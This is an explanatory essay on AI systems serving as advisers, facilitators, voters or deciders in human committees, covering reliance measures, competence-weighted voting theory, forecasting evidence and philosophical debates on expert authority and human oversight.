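# AI systems as members of human groups: how their analysis shapes collective decisions and where oversight fails

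## What it means for an AI system to be a member of a deciding group

An AI system is a member of a deciding group when it contributes analysis, arguments, facilitation or a vote to the group's decision. Most such systems are large language models, programs that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. Boards, panels and committees have begun to use them this way, and a few organisations have given one a formal seat.

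In a hypothetical example, a hospital committee of four has money for either a new scanner or a larger outpatient clinic. An AI system reads both proposals, estimates how many patients each would serve over ten years and recommends the scanner. Two members came to the meeting in favour of the clinic. During an hour of discussion, one of them changes her mind, and the committee votes three to one for the scanner.

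The hour of talk is deliberation, the exchange of information and reasons before a group decides. The vote is aggregation, the use of a rule, here simple majority, to turn separate judgements into one decision. Reliance means adopting an AI recommendation or letting it change one's own judgement, so the member who changed her mind relied on the AI. If the scanner is the worse project, she overrelied on it, meaning that she followed a wrong recommendation. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right.

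Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook contrary information. On this committee, members could accept the patient estimate without reading the evidence against it. They could also overlook that the scanner needs staff the hospital cannot hire, because the AI's analysis did not mention staffing. Independence means that members' errors are not linked by a shared source or by hearing one another. If two members had each consulted the same AI system the night before, they might both make the same error.

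Oversight is people's power and practical ability to examine, correct, reject or stop what an AI system recommends or does. The committee has full power because it can vote the scanner down, but it has the practical ability only if someone in the room can tell a good patient estimate from a bad one.

### The range of roles

An AI system has the least formal influence when one member consults it privately and then speaks for herself. Strictly speaking, it is not yet a member, because the group never hears from it and people do all the deliberating and deciding. But if several members consult the same system, it can still make their judgments less independent without anyone knowing.

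An AI adviser gives its recommendation to the whole group, and the humans weigh it, argue about it and choose. Psychologists studied this arrangement between people long before language models existed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of the research on reliance to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it.

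A facilitator manages the discussion and, at least nominally, does not judge the options. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups chose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. The researchers instructed the language model to make sure that everyone spoke and shared what they knew, and to keep track of the pros and cons. The people supplied the facts and made the choice. In *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) favour this role for systems that help groups pick a film or a holiday. They argue that members should mainly talk to one another, and that the system should help them do so rather than decide which options deserve attention.

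That boundary is hard to keep. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the AI system's instructions for a three-person group assessing applicants include a devil's advocate task. The system must identify the group's current favourite, select a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. The same instructions forbid any judgement about which attributes matter, but choosing a rival and strong reasons for it seems to require such a judgement. Steering means any shift in a group's decision caused by the AI's part in the discussion, intended or not, and a facilitator can steer without stating a view.

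An AI system that takes part in a group's discussion as a participant argues openly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two designs. In one, the system writes its own counterarguments, and in the other, a member who disagrees with the majority can pass an objection through the system. In both, the people still have to answer the argument and decide. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students imagined such roles for their own project teams. They valued an AI challenger because it would make difficult questions easier to raise, but they gave its judgement less weight than a teammate's. One student linked this to its inability to take responsibility for what it suggested. The students were describing how they expected to respond, and people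 may defer to an AI system more in a real meeting than they expect to.

A voter's judgement counts directly toward the group's decision. If the hospital committee gave its AI system a fifth vote, that vote would decide the outcome whenever the four people split evenly, but any three people who agreed could outvote it. The humans keep their own votes and still control the voting rule.

An AI system that is the sole decider needs no vote from anyone else. Jannach and colleagues describe an early and harmless case, the 1998 system MusicFX, which chose the radio stations in a fitness centre based on the preferences members had entered. For any important decision, people would also set the system's aim and limits beforehand and monitor the results.

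The human task changes when an AI system moves from advising a group to voting in it or deciding for it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adoption, in which people look at an AI suggestion and decide whether to use it, from delegation, in which they let the system act without seeing its output first. A committee can adopt or reject an adviser's recommendation case by case. When the system is a voter or the sole decider, the committee has mostly delegated, and has to judge in advance how far to trust the system on that type of question.

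Who moves first also matters. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements: the AI proposes and the human decides, the human proposes and the AI criticises, or the AI decides and the human observes. The hospital committee could use the same system in any of these ways.

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decisions and found 17 recurring roles. Eleven of the papers had the model gather opinions into a consensus, eight had it argue for an alternative to a decision, and two had it support minority opinions. When Chappidi and colleagues tested different roles on real clinical cases, the choice of role could alter the model's output. So a hospital that tested a system only as an adviser would not know how it performs as a facilitator.

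### How to measure the two errors

Simply counting how often a group goes along with its AI member is not very informative, because the group might have made the same choice anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases in which the human and the AI recommend different things:

Reliance = P(final choice matches the AI | AI and human recommendations differ)

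The vertical bar means "given that". The two error rates use a different condition, the correctness of the recommendation:

Overreliance = P(follow | AI wrong)

Underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

Published figures for overreliance and underreliance are comparable only if they use the same denominators. Suppose a committee takes 100 decisions and its AI system is right on 90 of them. The committee follows 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, so its overreliance is 60% and its underreliance is 10%. Someone who divided both counts by all 100 decisions would report 6% and 9%, and might conclude that the committee trusts the system too little.

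Researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance on AI. Suppose that one member of the hospital committee wanted the scanner before the AI recommended it, and that the scanner turns out to be the wrong choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. About ten used a definition under which he overrelied, because he accepted wrong advice. Another ten would exclude him because the advice did not change his mind. They count only cases in which one of the two judgements, the person's first or the AI's, was right and the other was wrong. This second approach comes closer to measuring what the AI caused, but it requires a record of what people thought before they saw the advice.

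The evidence has limits when applied to committees. Twenty of those 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly all research on AI assistance pairs one person with one system.

### AI analysis in late 2026

An AI member can now analyse at least some questions better than the people around it. The best measurements of this come from forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

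In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting public events. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

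Contests in which AI systems and people forecast at the same time avoid this problem, and their results are similar. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance; in the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so parity holds for the best systems, not necessarily for the one a committee buys.

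AI systems have also improved at mathematics. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because models now solve important open mathematical problems, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, lists among forecasters' underestimates the 5% chance they gave that summer that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of prize questions, within the year.

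The hospital committee needs to know how many patients it will treat if it buys the scanner and how many if it enlarges the clinic. These are conditional questions, so none of the above settles how well an AI system can advise the committee. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still below top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder, because hospitals that buy scanners may differ from those that don't, so a forecast of what usually follows a purchase may not show what the purchase causes. Nobody had yet published a study of how well AI systems make causal forecasts of this kind, and researchers would have to wait decades for the results of long-range forecasts.

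### Why better analysis is harder to oversee

An organisation usually has someone at least as skilled as the person who did the work check it. In a group with a superior AI member, the people who must find the system's errors are less skilled at the task than the system is.

The same checking that helps a group with a mediocre AI system can do harm with a good one. The committee with 100 decisions caught 4 of the AI's 10 errors but rejected 9 correct recommendations. If each decision has only two options, it ends with 15 mistakes, compared with 10 if it had followed every recommendation. With a weaker system that is right 70 times in 100, the same committee, with the same error rates, would catch 12 of the 30 errors and reject 7 correct recommendations. It would end with 25 mistakes, compared with 30 if it followed every recommendation.

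In general, if p is the probability that the AI is right, O the rate of overreliance and U the rate of underreliance, checking reduces the number of mistakes only when

(1 − p)(1 − O) > pU

The left side is the share of decisions in which people catch an error, and the right side is the share in which they discard a correct recommendation. As p rises, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to discard. This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally serious, although some do more harm than others. A committee might sensibly accept several minor mistakes to prevent one disastrous one.

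Zhu and colleagues studied a bargaining game in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI system that outperformed human traders. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own. But when players could edit or ignore those proposals, they drifted back towards ordinary human trades, and groups gained significantly only when players could let the system act for them. Players still liked the advisory version best (44%, against 19% for full delegation). It is easy to define a better trade in a chip game because the payoff is known, but hospital staff may care about things that an AI's estimate leaves out. Overriding its recommendation can then be right even if doing so lowers the measured score.

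People can oversee an AI member well when its mistakes are easy to detect. Gor and colleagues ran quiz matches in which experienced players could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. By their estimate, eight of nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI active throughout. The AI systems in these matches were right on between 30% and 80% of questions, and the players learned within moments whether an answer was correct. Oversight can also be easier in mathematics, where a reader can often check a proof that she could never have found.

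The hospital committee has neither advantage. It will wait years to learn how many patients the scanner served, and it will never observe what the clinic would have done with the same money. Members who cannot test the estimate directly have to rely on signs such as the system's past record, the quality of its explanation and its stated confidence. Stated confidence may be a very poor guide. When humans and AI disagreed in the quiz matches, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence did about as well as chance, although the models were older than those of late 2026.

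## How much weight a more accurate member should have

A committee that cannot test an AI member's analysis may still know how often the AI has been right. Voting theory specifies exactly how much that record should count, under conditions that real committees only partly meet. The theory starts from each member's competence, the probability that the member judges a given kind of question correctly.

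### The Condorcet jury theorem

In *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), the French mathematician Condorcet used probability theory to study how likely a group is to reach a correct decision. A jury decides correctly when it convicts a guilty defendant or frees an innocent one. For an election, according to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures*, he meant the choice that would best serve the common good. He assumed that voters honestly try to find that choice and sometimes fail.

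His jury theorem is about a yes-or-no question. Every member has the same competence p, the members' errors are independent, and the majority decides. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

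P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. With a competence of 0.6, three members are right 64.8% of the time and seven are right 71.0% of the time. Larger groups do better because the members who are right can outvote the ones who are wrong.

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list two further conditions: there are exactly two options, one of them correct, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. They show that unequal competence does little to reduce the accuracy of very large groups, as long as average competence is above one half.

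*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers a five-member group in which two members are each right 90% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best members alone. If the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide by majority when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The less accurate members can therefore improve this group's decisions, but only if their votes have less weight.

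### Weighting votes by competence

Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for people who share an objective but differ in ability. Shapley had proved the same theorem in 1979, and then learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. The most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

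w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the option with the larger total. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the member is right, so a member who is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Before the vote, the odds that "yes" is correct are even. A "yes" from a member with 9-to-1 odds of being right multiplies those even odds by 9, and a "no" from the same member divides them by 9. Because the members vote independently, the group can multiply their odds together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the option with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct given all the votes, and no other rule can do better on average.

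A member who is right half the time gets no weight. If a member is right less than half the time, the weight is negative, meaning that the group should count that member's vote as evidence for the opposite option.

Each member's weight depends only on that member's own competence, but their influence also depends on who else is in the group. In Shapley and Grofman's example, three members have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule lets the third decide alone. If the first member improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that in a group of two, the more competent member always decides. A person paired with a more accurate AI system would therefore have no influence.

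### Five people and an AI member

Suppose a committee has five people, each with a competence of 0.65, and an AI member with a competence of 0.90. Each person's weight is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The AI's is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20, which makes its vote worth roughly three and a half human votes.

The AI loses only if all five people oppose it, by 3.10 to 2.20. If one person sides with the AI and the other four oppose it, the AI's side wins by 2.82 to 2.48.

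By the formula above, the majority of the five people alone is right 76.5% of the time. The AI alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted group is right if the AI is right and at least one person agrees with it, or if the AI is wrong and all five people are right:

0.90 × (1 − 0.35^5) + 0.10 × 0.65^5 ≈ 0.907

Adding five people to the AI therefore raises accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. All five oppose the AI in about one decision in 60, and they are right in 71% of those cases. When four people oppose the AI and one supports it, the rule follows the AI, but the AI is right in only 58% of such cases, so the committee should treat the decision as far from certain.

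Once the AI's odds of being correct exceed (0.65/0.35)^5, about 22 to 1, it outweighs all five people together and its vote alone decides the outcome. Those odds correspond to a competence of about 0.957.

A human expert can dominate a group in the same way. *Towards Group Learning* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) describes five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the best weights, the most competent expert outweighs the other four combined, and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% with equal weights. But weighting often gains little. The paper cites simulations in which the best weights were not much more accurate than equal ones, and Grofman and colleagues expected the same for large groups. Weights matter most when one member is far better than the rest, as an AI member may well be.

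### If the AI is less accurate than its record

Now keep the same weights, but suppose that the AI's true competence on this kind of question is 0.70. The group's accuracy becomes

0.70 × (1 − 0.35^5) + 0.30 × 0.65^5 ≈ 0.731

The committee would have done better without the AI, at 76.5%. With these weights, the AI makes the group less accurate whenever its true competence is below about 0.74.

The problem is the AI's weight, because an AI with a competence of 0.70 is still the most accurate member. Its correct weight would be 0.85, enough to overturn a 3–2 majority of the people but not a 4–1 majority. With that weight, the group would be right 79.1% of the time.

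With five equally competent people, the exact weight matters only through which human majorities the AI can overturn. That leaves four possible rules:

| What the AI's vote can overturn | AI's weight, in human votes | Best rule if the AI's competence is | Group accuracy if it is 0.90 | Group accuracy if it is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human majority | Under 1 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
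| A 3–2 majority | 1 to 3 | 0.65 to 0.865 | 89.4% | 79.1% |
| A 3–2 or 4–1 majority | 3 to 5 | 0.865 to 0.957 | 90.7% | 73.1% |
| Any majority, even 5–0 | Over 5 | Over 0.957 | 90.0% | 70.0% |

Limiting the AI to less weight than three human votes lowers the committee's accuracy by 1.3 points if the AI is as good as its record, but raises it by 6 points if the AI's true competence is 0.70. If those are the only two possibilities, the committee should allow the larger weight only when it is at least 82% sure that the AI is as good as its record.

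Even if every answer was scored correctly, a member's overall record can differ from its accuracy on the questions a group faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that competence depends on the type of question. Someone who is usually right about guilt and innocence may usually be wrong when the witnesses are liars who seem honest. An AI that is right on 95% of routine questions and 70% of unusual ones will have an overall record of 90% if four in five questions are routine. But if staff settle the routine questions themselves and send only the unusual ones to a committee, the AI will be right on only 70% of the committee's questions.

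### Estimating the AI's competence

To estimate the AI's competence, a committee has to record its recommendations before the outcomes are known and later score them as right or wrong. The committee should decide in advance which questions belong together and what will count as right. Otherwise it could explain away failures by moving them to another category. It should also record its members' judgements on the same questions, since the AI's weight is relative to theirs. If the supplier replaces the model, the old record may no longer apply.

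Testing the AI on old cases is faster, but its training data may include their outcomes. Old cases also show no outcome for the option the committee rejected.

The number of cases needed depends on what the committee wants to establish. Suppose that the AI turns out to be right on 90% of the scored recommendations. These are the 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

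- 18 right out of 20: competence between about 70% and 97%
- 27 right out of 30: between about 74% and 97%
- 90 right out of 100: between about 83% and 94%

Thirty cases are therefore just enough to show that the heavy weight of 2.20 is unlikely to make this committee worse than the people alone. To show that it is better than a weight that overturns only 3–2 majorities, the committee needs a lower bound above 0.865, which takes nearly 400 cases. A committee that makes ten such decisions a year would need three years to reach thirty cases and almost forty years to reach the larger number, plus the wait for outcomes.

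A mathematical guarantee takes even more cases. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove how many past cases are enough to bring every estimated weight close to the correct one. For this committee, their condition requires about 5,500 scored recommendations from the AI to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no weight is off by more than 0.5, though fewer would usually be enough.

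A small sample can also give the AI infinite weight, because its estimated odds are infinite if it has been right 20 times out of 20. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, each member's estimated competence minus one half. In the example, each person would get 0.15 and the AI 0.40. The AI's vote would be worth 2.7 human votes, so it could overturn a 3–2 majority but not a 4–1 majority. Even with a perfect record, its vote would be worth only 3.3 human votes.

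Berend and Kontorovich note that this rule cannot make full use of one exceptionally competent member. They also prove that no rule based on past records is best for every possible level of true competence. So the committee has to choose whether to risk giving an excellent AI too little weight or a mediocre one too much.

Grofman and colleagues show that when outcomes never become known, a group can estimate a member's competence from how often that member agrees with the majority. In the example, an AI that is right 90% of the time would agree with the majority of the five people 71% of the time, because the people are often wrong. It would agree with any one of them 62% of the time. People who measure a more accurate AI this way will underrate it unless they correct for their own errors.

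Underrating everyone in this way may do little harm. In Abramowitz and Mattei's example, a judge with a competence of 0.6 who weights the five experts by how often he expects to agree with them still gets a group accuracy of 89.8%, when the best possible is 90%. His weights are all too small, but they keep the experts in the right order. Overrating one member is more dangerous, and weighting by agreement can cause it if the people and the AI share the same mistakes, or if the people have heard the AI's view before giving theirs.

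### Linked errors

Members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared evidence, shared methods and even a noisy room can link their votes. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is true of many expert panels and arguably of every courtroom. Adding members to such a group adds more readings of the same evidence. If the evidence is misleading, even a very large majority will probably be wrong.

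In the example, the five people improve on the AI only because they are sometimes right when it is wrong. Suppose they are still right 65% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the questions the AI gets wrong, because the same misleading file affected them too. The weighted group is then right 89.9% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. If the people form their views using the same model as the AI member, their errors could overlap with the AI's much more.

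Even a modest tendency to follow one person can make a large group only as accurate as that person. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which everyone has a competence of 0.6 and each member copies a leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is right, 68% of the members are right on average, so the majority is right. When the leader is wrong, only 48% are right, so the majority is wrong too.

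Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing members into blocs whose errors are linked, estimating the competence of each bloc as a whole, and giving each bloc a single weight. A committee could apply this to an AI system by treating the AI and the members who relied on it as one bloc. The committee would need to know who had consulted the AI, and members may not remember how much of their opinion came from it.

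### Unequal costs and more than two options

Buying a useless scanner may do more harm than missing a good one. The rule can account for this by requiring a larger margin. If a bad purchase is ten times as harmful as a missed opportunity, the total weight in favour has to exceed the total against by at least ln 10, or about 2.30.

With the weights from the example, the AI and three people voting for the scanner have a margin of 2.82, so the purchase goes ahead. The AI and two people have a margin of 1.58, and five people without the AI have 0.90, which are both too small. The committee buys the scanner only if both the AI and a majority of the people support it. Shapley and Grofman make a similar adjustment, without changing the individual weights, when one option is more likely to be right from the start or more desirable in itself. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules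 special?*, use the members' ability, the size of the group and its initial bias towards the status quo to calculate how large a special majority should be.

A single accuracy figure can also hide whether an AI system more often approves bad purchases or rejects good ones. Suppose a system recommends 98% of good purchases but also 18% of bad ones. If half of all proposed purchases are good, it is right 90% of the time. Its "yes" should get a weight of ln(0.98/0.18), about 1.69, and its "no" a weight of ln(0.82/0.02), about 3.71. In the five-person committee, its "no" should outweigh everyone else combined, but its "yes" should overturn only a 3–2 majority.

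Committees often have more than two options. The hospital could lease a scanner, or postpone the decision for a year. Shapley and Grofman suggest breaking such choices into a series of two-way votes, but acknowledge that the choice of procedure affects accuracy. Condorcet found a case in which every option loses a two-way vote to another option.

The two-option formula can also give badly wrong weights when a committee has more than two options. An AI that picks the right one of four options 45% of the time would get a negative weight, although guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, its correct weight is ln(3 × 0.45/0.55), or about 0.90. The committee therefore has to record which wrong options the AI picks as well as how often it is wrong.

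### Disagreement about aims

Nitzan and Paroush's theorem applies to people with identical objectives. Shapley and Grofman likewise say that their models do not apply when people's preferences make agreement on the criteria impossible, even in principle. They add that many apparent disagreements about ends are about consequences. Two members who argue over the scanner may both want to treat as many patients as possible and disagree only about which project would do that.

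Another member might prefer the clinic because it would serve people who now receive no care, even if it treated fewer patients in total. The AI's record of estimating patient numbers is not evidence for or against her view. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. If they don't, no member can be more or less competent at answering them, and the formula can't be applied.

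A committee could weight its members' estimates of patient numbers by their past accuracy, then vote equally on how much priority the worst-off patients should have. Separating these questions is difficult if the AI gives only a single recommendation, because the choices behind it, such as counting patients over ten years rather than thirty, already reflect judgements about what matters. The committee could instead ask the AI for a separate estimate for each aim and combine the estimates itself.

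### Choosing a weight

The case for giving an AI member a large weight is strongest for factual questions that come up often, have two clear answers and have outcomes the group can score. Whether an invoice is fraudulent might be such a question. If the AI were clearly more accurate than the staff over hundreds of scored cases, the group could reasonably let it overrule nearly everyone, and refusing to would cause avoidable errors.

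*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) supports giving the most competent member even more weight. It compares following that member with taking a simple majority vote when the group only partly knows its members' abilities. Under the paper's assumptions about how expertise varies, following the expert is far more likely than majority rule to be the best possible rule, especially in a large panel. But a committee also needs to know how much it would lose by following the wrong expert, and it can choose a rule between these two.

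A smaller weight is easier to defend for the hospital's decision, because few cases have been scored and outcomes take a long time to learn. The committee could let the AI settle a 3–2 split and let any four people overrule it. The committee could apply this rule without logarithms, and by the figures above it would lose little if the AI proved excellent.

The model does not justify permanently giving a more accurate member extra votes on every question, because someone who is competent on one kind of question may not be competent on another. It also covers only how to combine judgements that members have already formed, not whether greater accuracy gives anyone a right to decide.

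## Whether better analysis gives a right to decide

An AI member's accuracy might be a reason for the other members to believe its analysis and, separately, a reason for the group to let it decide. Philosophers debated both claims long before language models existed, mostly with human experts in mind.

### The case for deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential argument for complete deference, and *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) calls it the Track Record Argument. Suppose a committee member knows that an AI system is right more often than she is. She makes up her own mind first, then gives the AI's answer some extra weight where the two disagree. She makes mistakes at the AI's rate when she sides with it, and at a higher rate when she keeps her own answer. She would therefore do best to follow the AI every time.

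In the five-person committee above, the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 65%. If their errors are independent, each person disagrees with the AI on 38% of yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 83% of those. A member who keeps her own answer in one out of five disagreements, chosen at random, and otherwise adopts the AI's answer will be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if she always adopts it.

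Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from political authority to belief. In her view, an authority's judgement gives a person a pre-emptive reason, which replaces the person's own reasons on the question. The person still has those reasons but does not weigh them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being late. Zagzebski thinks such deference is rational when a person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working out the answer alone.

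Weighing advice against one's own view can also bring back the fault that the advice should correct. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexist remarks and knows that a colleague is good at it. If this person weighs the colleague's word against their own impressions, they use the same unreliable judgement to do so. A committee that overrates projects championed by senior doctors would have this problem whenever it weighed an AI's estimate against its own view.

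### Expert judgement as evidence

Lackey nevertheless rejects pre-emption. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop treating a physician as an authority if he tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey points out that the patient can recognise this advice as absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows. Pre-emption also gives a committee no way to choose between two AI systems that contradict each other.

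According to Lackey, the Track Record Argument does not require anyone to set their own reasons aside. A person who treated an expert's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighed the rest would be just as accurate. She would do even better if she followed the expert except when certain that the expert was wrong.

This last claim holds only if the member's certainty is reliable. In the example, overriding the AI improves her accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does so. On average, she is right in 17% of all disagreements, so she needs to know something decisive, such as that the hospital cannot hire staff for the scanner.

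Lackey thinks of experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence, as an expert witness's is for a jury. Advisers must also be able to answer questions. She imagines an oncologist who correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but who is relying solely on a competent colleague's word and cannot explain what the tests showed. A committee chair who announces an AI's ranking without understanding it is in the same position. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) likewise argues that language models acting as advisers should be credible providers of reasons as well as reliable sources.

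When people cannot tell which expert is more accurate, Lackey suggests looking at who explains clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. These are poor tests of a language model, which can be patient and fluent but still wrong. *Expertise and Authority*, a 2019 defence of the authority view, argues that a better account of authority can avoid Lackey's criticisms and has advantages over the adviser view.

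### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning they are much better placed than their users to know about a subject. He bases this on their reliability and does not require them to have beliefs. But he thinks complete deference to them is riskier than deference to human experts. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. They also set aside their own reasons when they defer, and an opaque system gives them none in return. This second problem applies more to systems that only output a diagnosis than to language models, which do give reasons.

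Lange's alternative is to defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The scanner's missing staff would fall under the fourth exception. The third is hard to apply on a committee with a superior AI member, because none of the people is comparably reliable and a second AI system may share the first one's errors. The people also have to judge for themselves whether an exception applies. If they find one every time they dislike a recommendation, they will lose most of the benefit of deferring. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some clinically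 validated medical imaging systems come close.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert. They rely on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the abilities and character of the knower. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. Whether an AI system is an expert depends partly on what "expert" means, so a committee can accept their view and still have good reason to believe a well-tested forecast.

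### Why an expert is not automatically the boss

A patient can believe her doctor's diagnosis and still refuse the operation. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over the rest. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He adds that reasonable citizens could doubt whether the proposed experts, such as economists, know best.

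Consent might give an AI a right to decide that better analysis alone does not. Committee members who agree to be bound by an AI's recommendations have given it some authority over themselves. But the hospital's patients have not agreed to this, and Estlund notes that most citizens likewise never consented to their government.

In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that majorities boss people around too, often without knowing better. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund concedes that a majority exercises power just as a panel of experts would, and says that some bosses can be legitimate. He argues that anyone who holds power needs a justification for it beyond expertise. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that this standard is too strict. He thinks Estlund's case against rule by experts would also defeat democracy.

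Poor decisions also wrong the people they affect. Jason Brennan, whose reply to Estlund appears in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that rule by the well-informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. His argument requires only that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that experts deserve power. If the hospital committee ignored good analysis and bought a useless machine, patients who went without care would have a serious complaint, even if the members had equal votes.

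That complaint is against incompetence, though, and does not show that the most accurate member should decide alone. A committee could be less accurate than the AI without wronging anyone if it studies the AI's analysis, checks what it can, and has good reasons for departing from that analysis.

Expertise is also less useful as a basis for authority when people struggle to recognise it. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives lose their value if following the right expert is no easier than judging the matter oneself. The hospital committee would need nearly 400 scored cases to justify giving its AI the heavier weight, and its members might find it easier to decide about the scanner themselves.

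In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's objection does not rule out every form of expert rule, but he gives another reason for caution. The way a group decides can change which options it has, so less expert people might do better than experts if they have better options, even if they choose among them imperfectly. For example, if radiographers would work with a new scanner only after having a say in its purchase, an AI that decided alone would not have the option of buying a scanner they would use.

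### Decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher builds on Estlund's argument. He defines algocracy as governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and constrain how people take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both. Such systems can therefore threaten legitimacy even when their decisions are good.

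Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has space. Workers understand the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher thinks this rough understanding is not enough for public decisions. If an algorithm selects people for a tax investigation, citizens should be able to examine the factors behind the selection, though they do not need to know every technical detail.

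Human control does not guarantee this understanding. Danaher borrows a distinction from debates about military drones. With a human "in the loop", a system acts only on command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can override it. In both cases, people may be unable to question a recommendation because the reasons for it are too complex for them to interpret. A language model can explain its recommendation in ordinary words, but members may not know whether the explanation is accurate.

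Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, so he does not conclude that people should reject every opaque system. Algorithms that catch more tax evaders help pay for public services, and some might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although designers can build in their own biases. By the same reasoning, an opaque system that prevented many deaths could be preferable to a transparent committee that did not.

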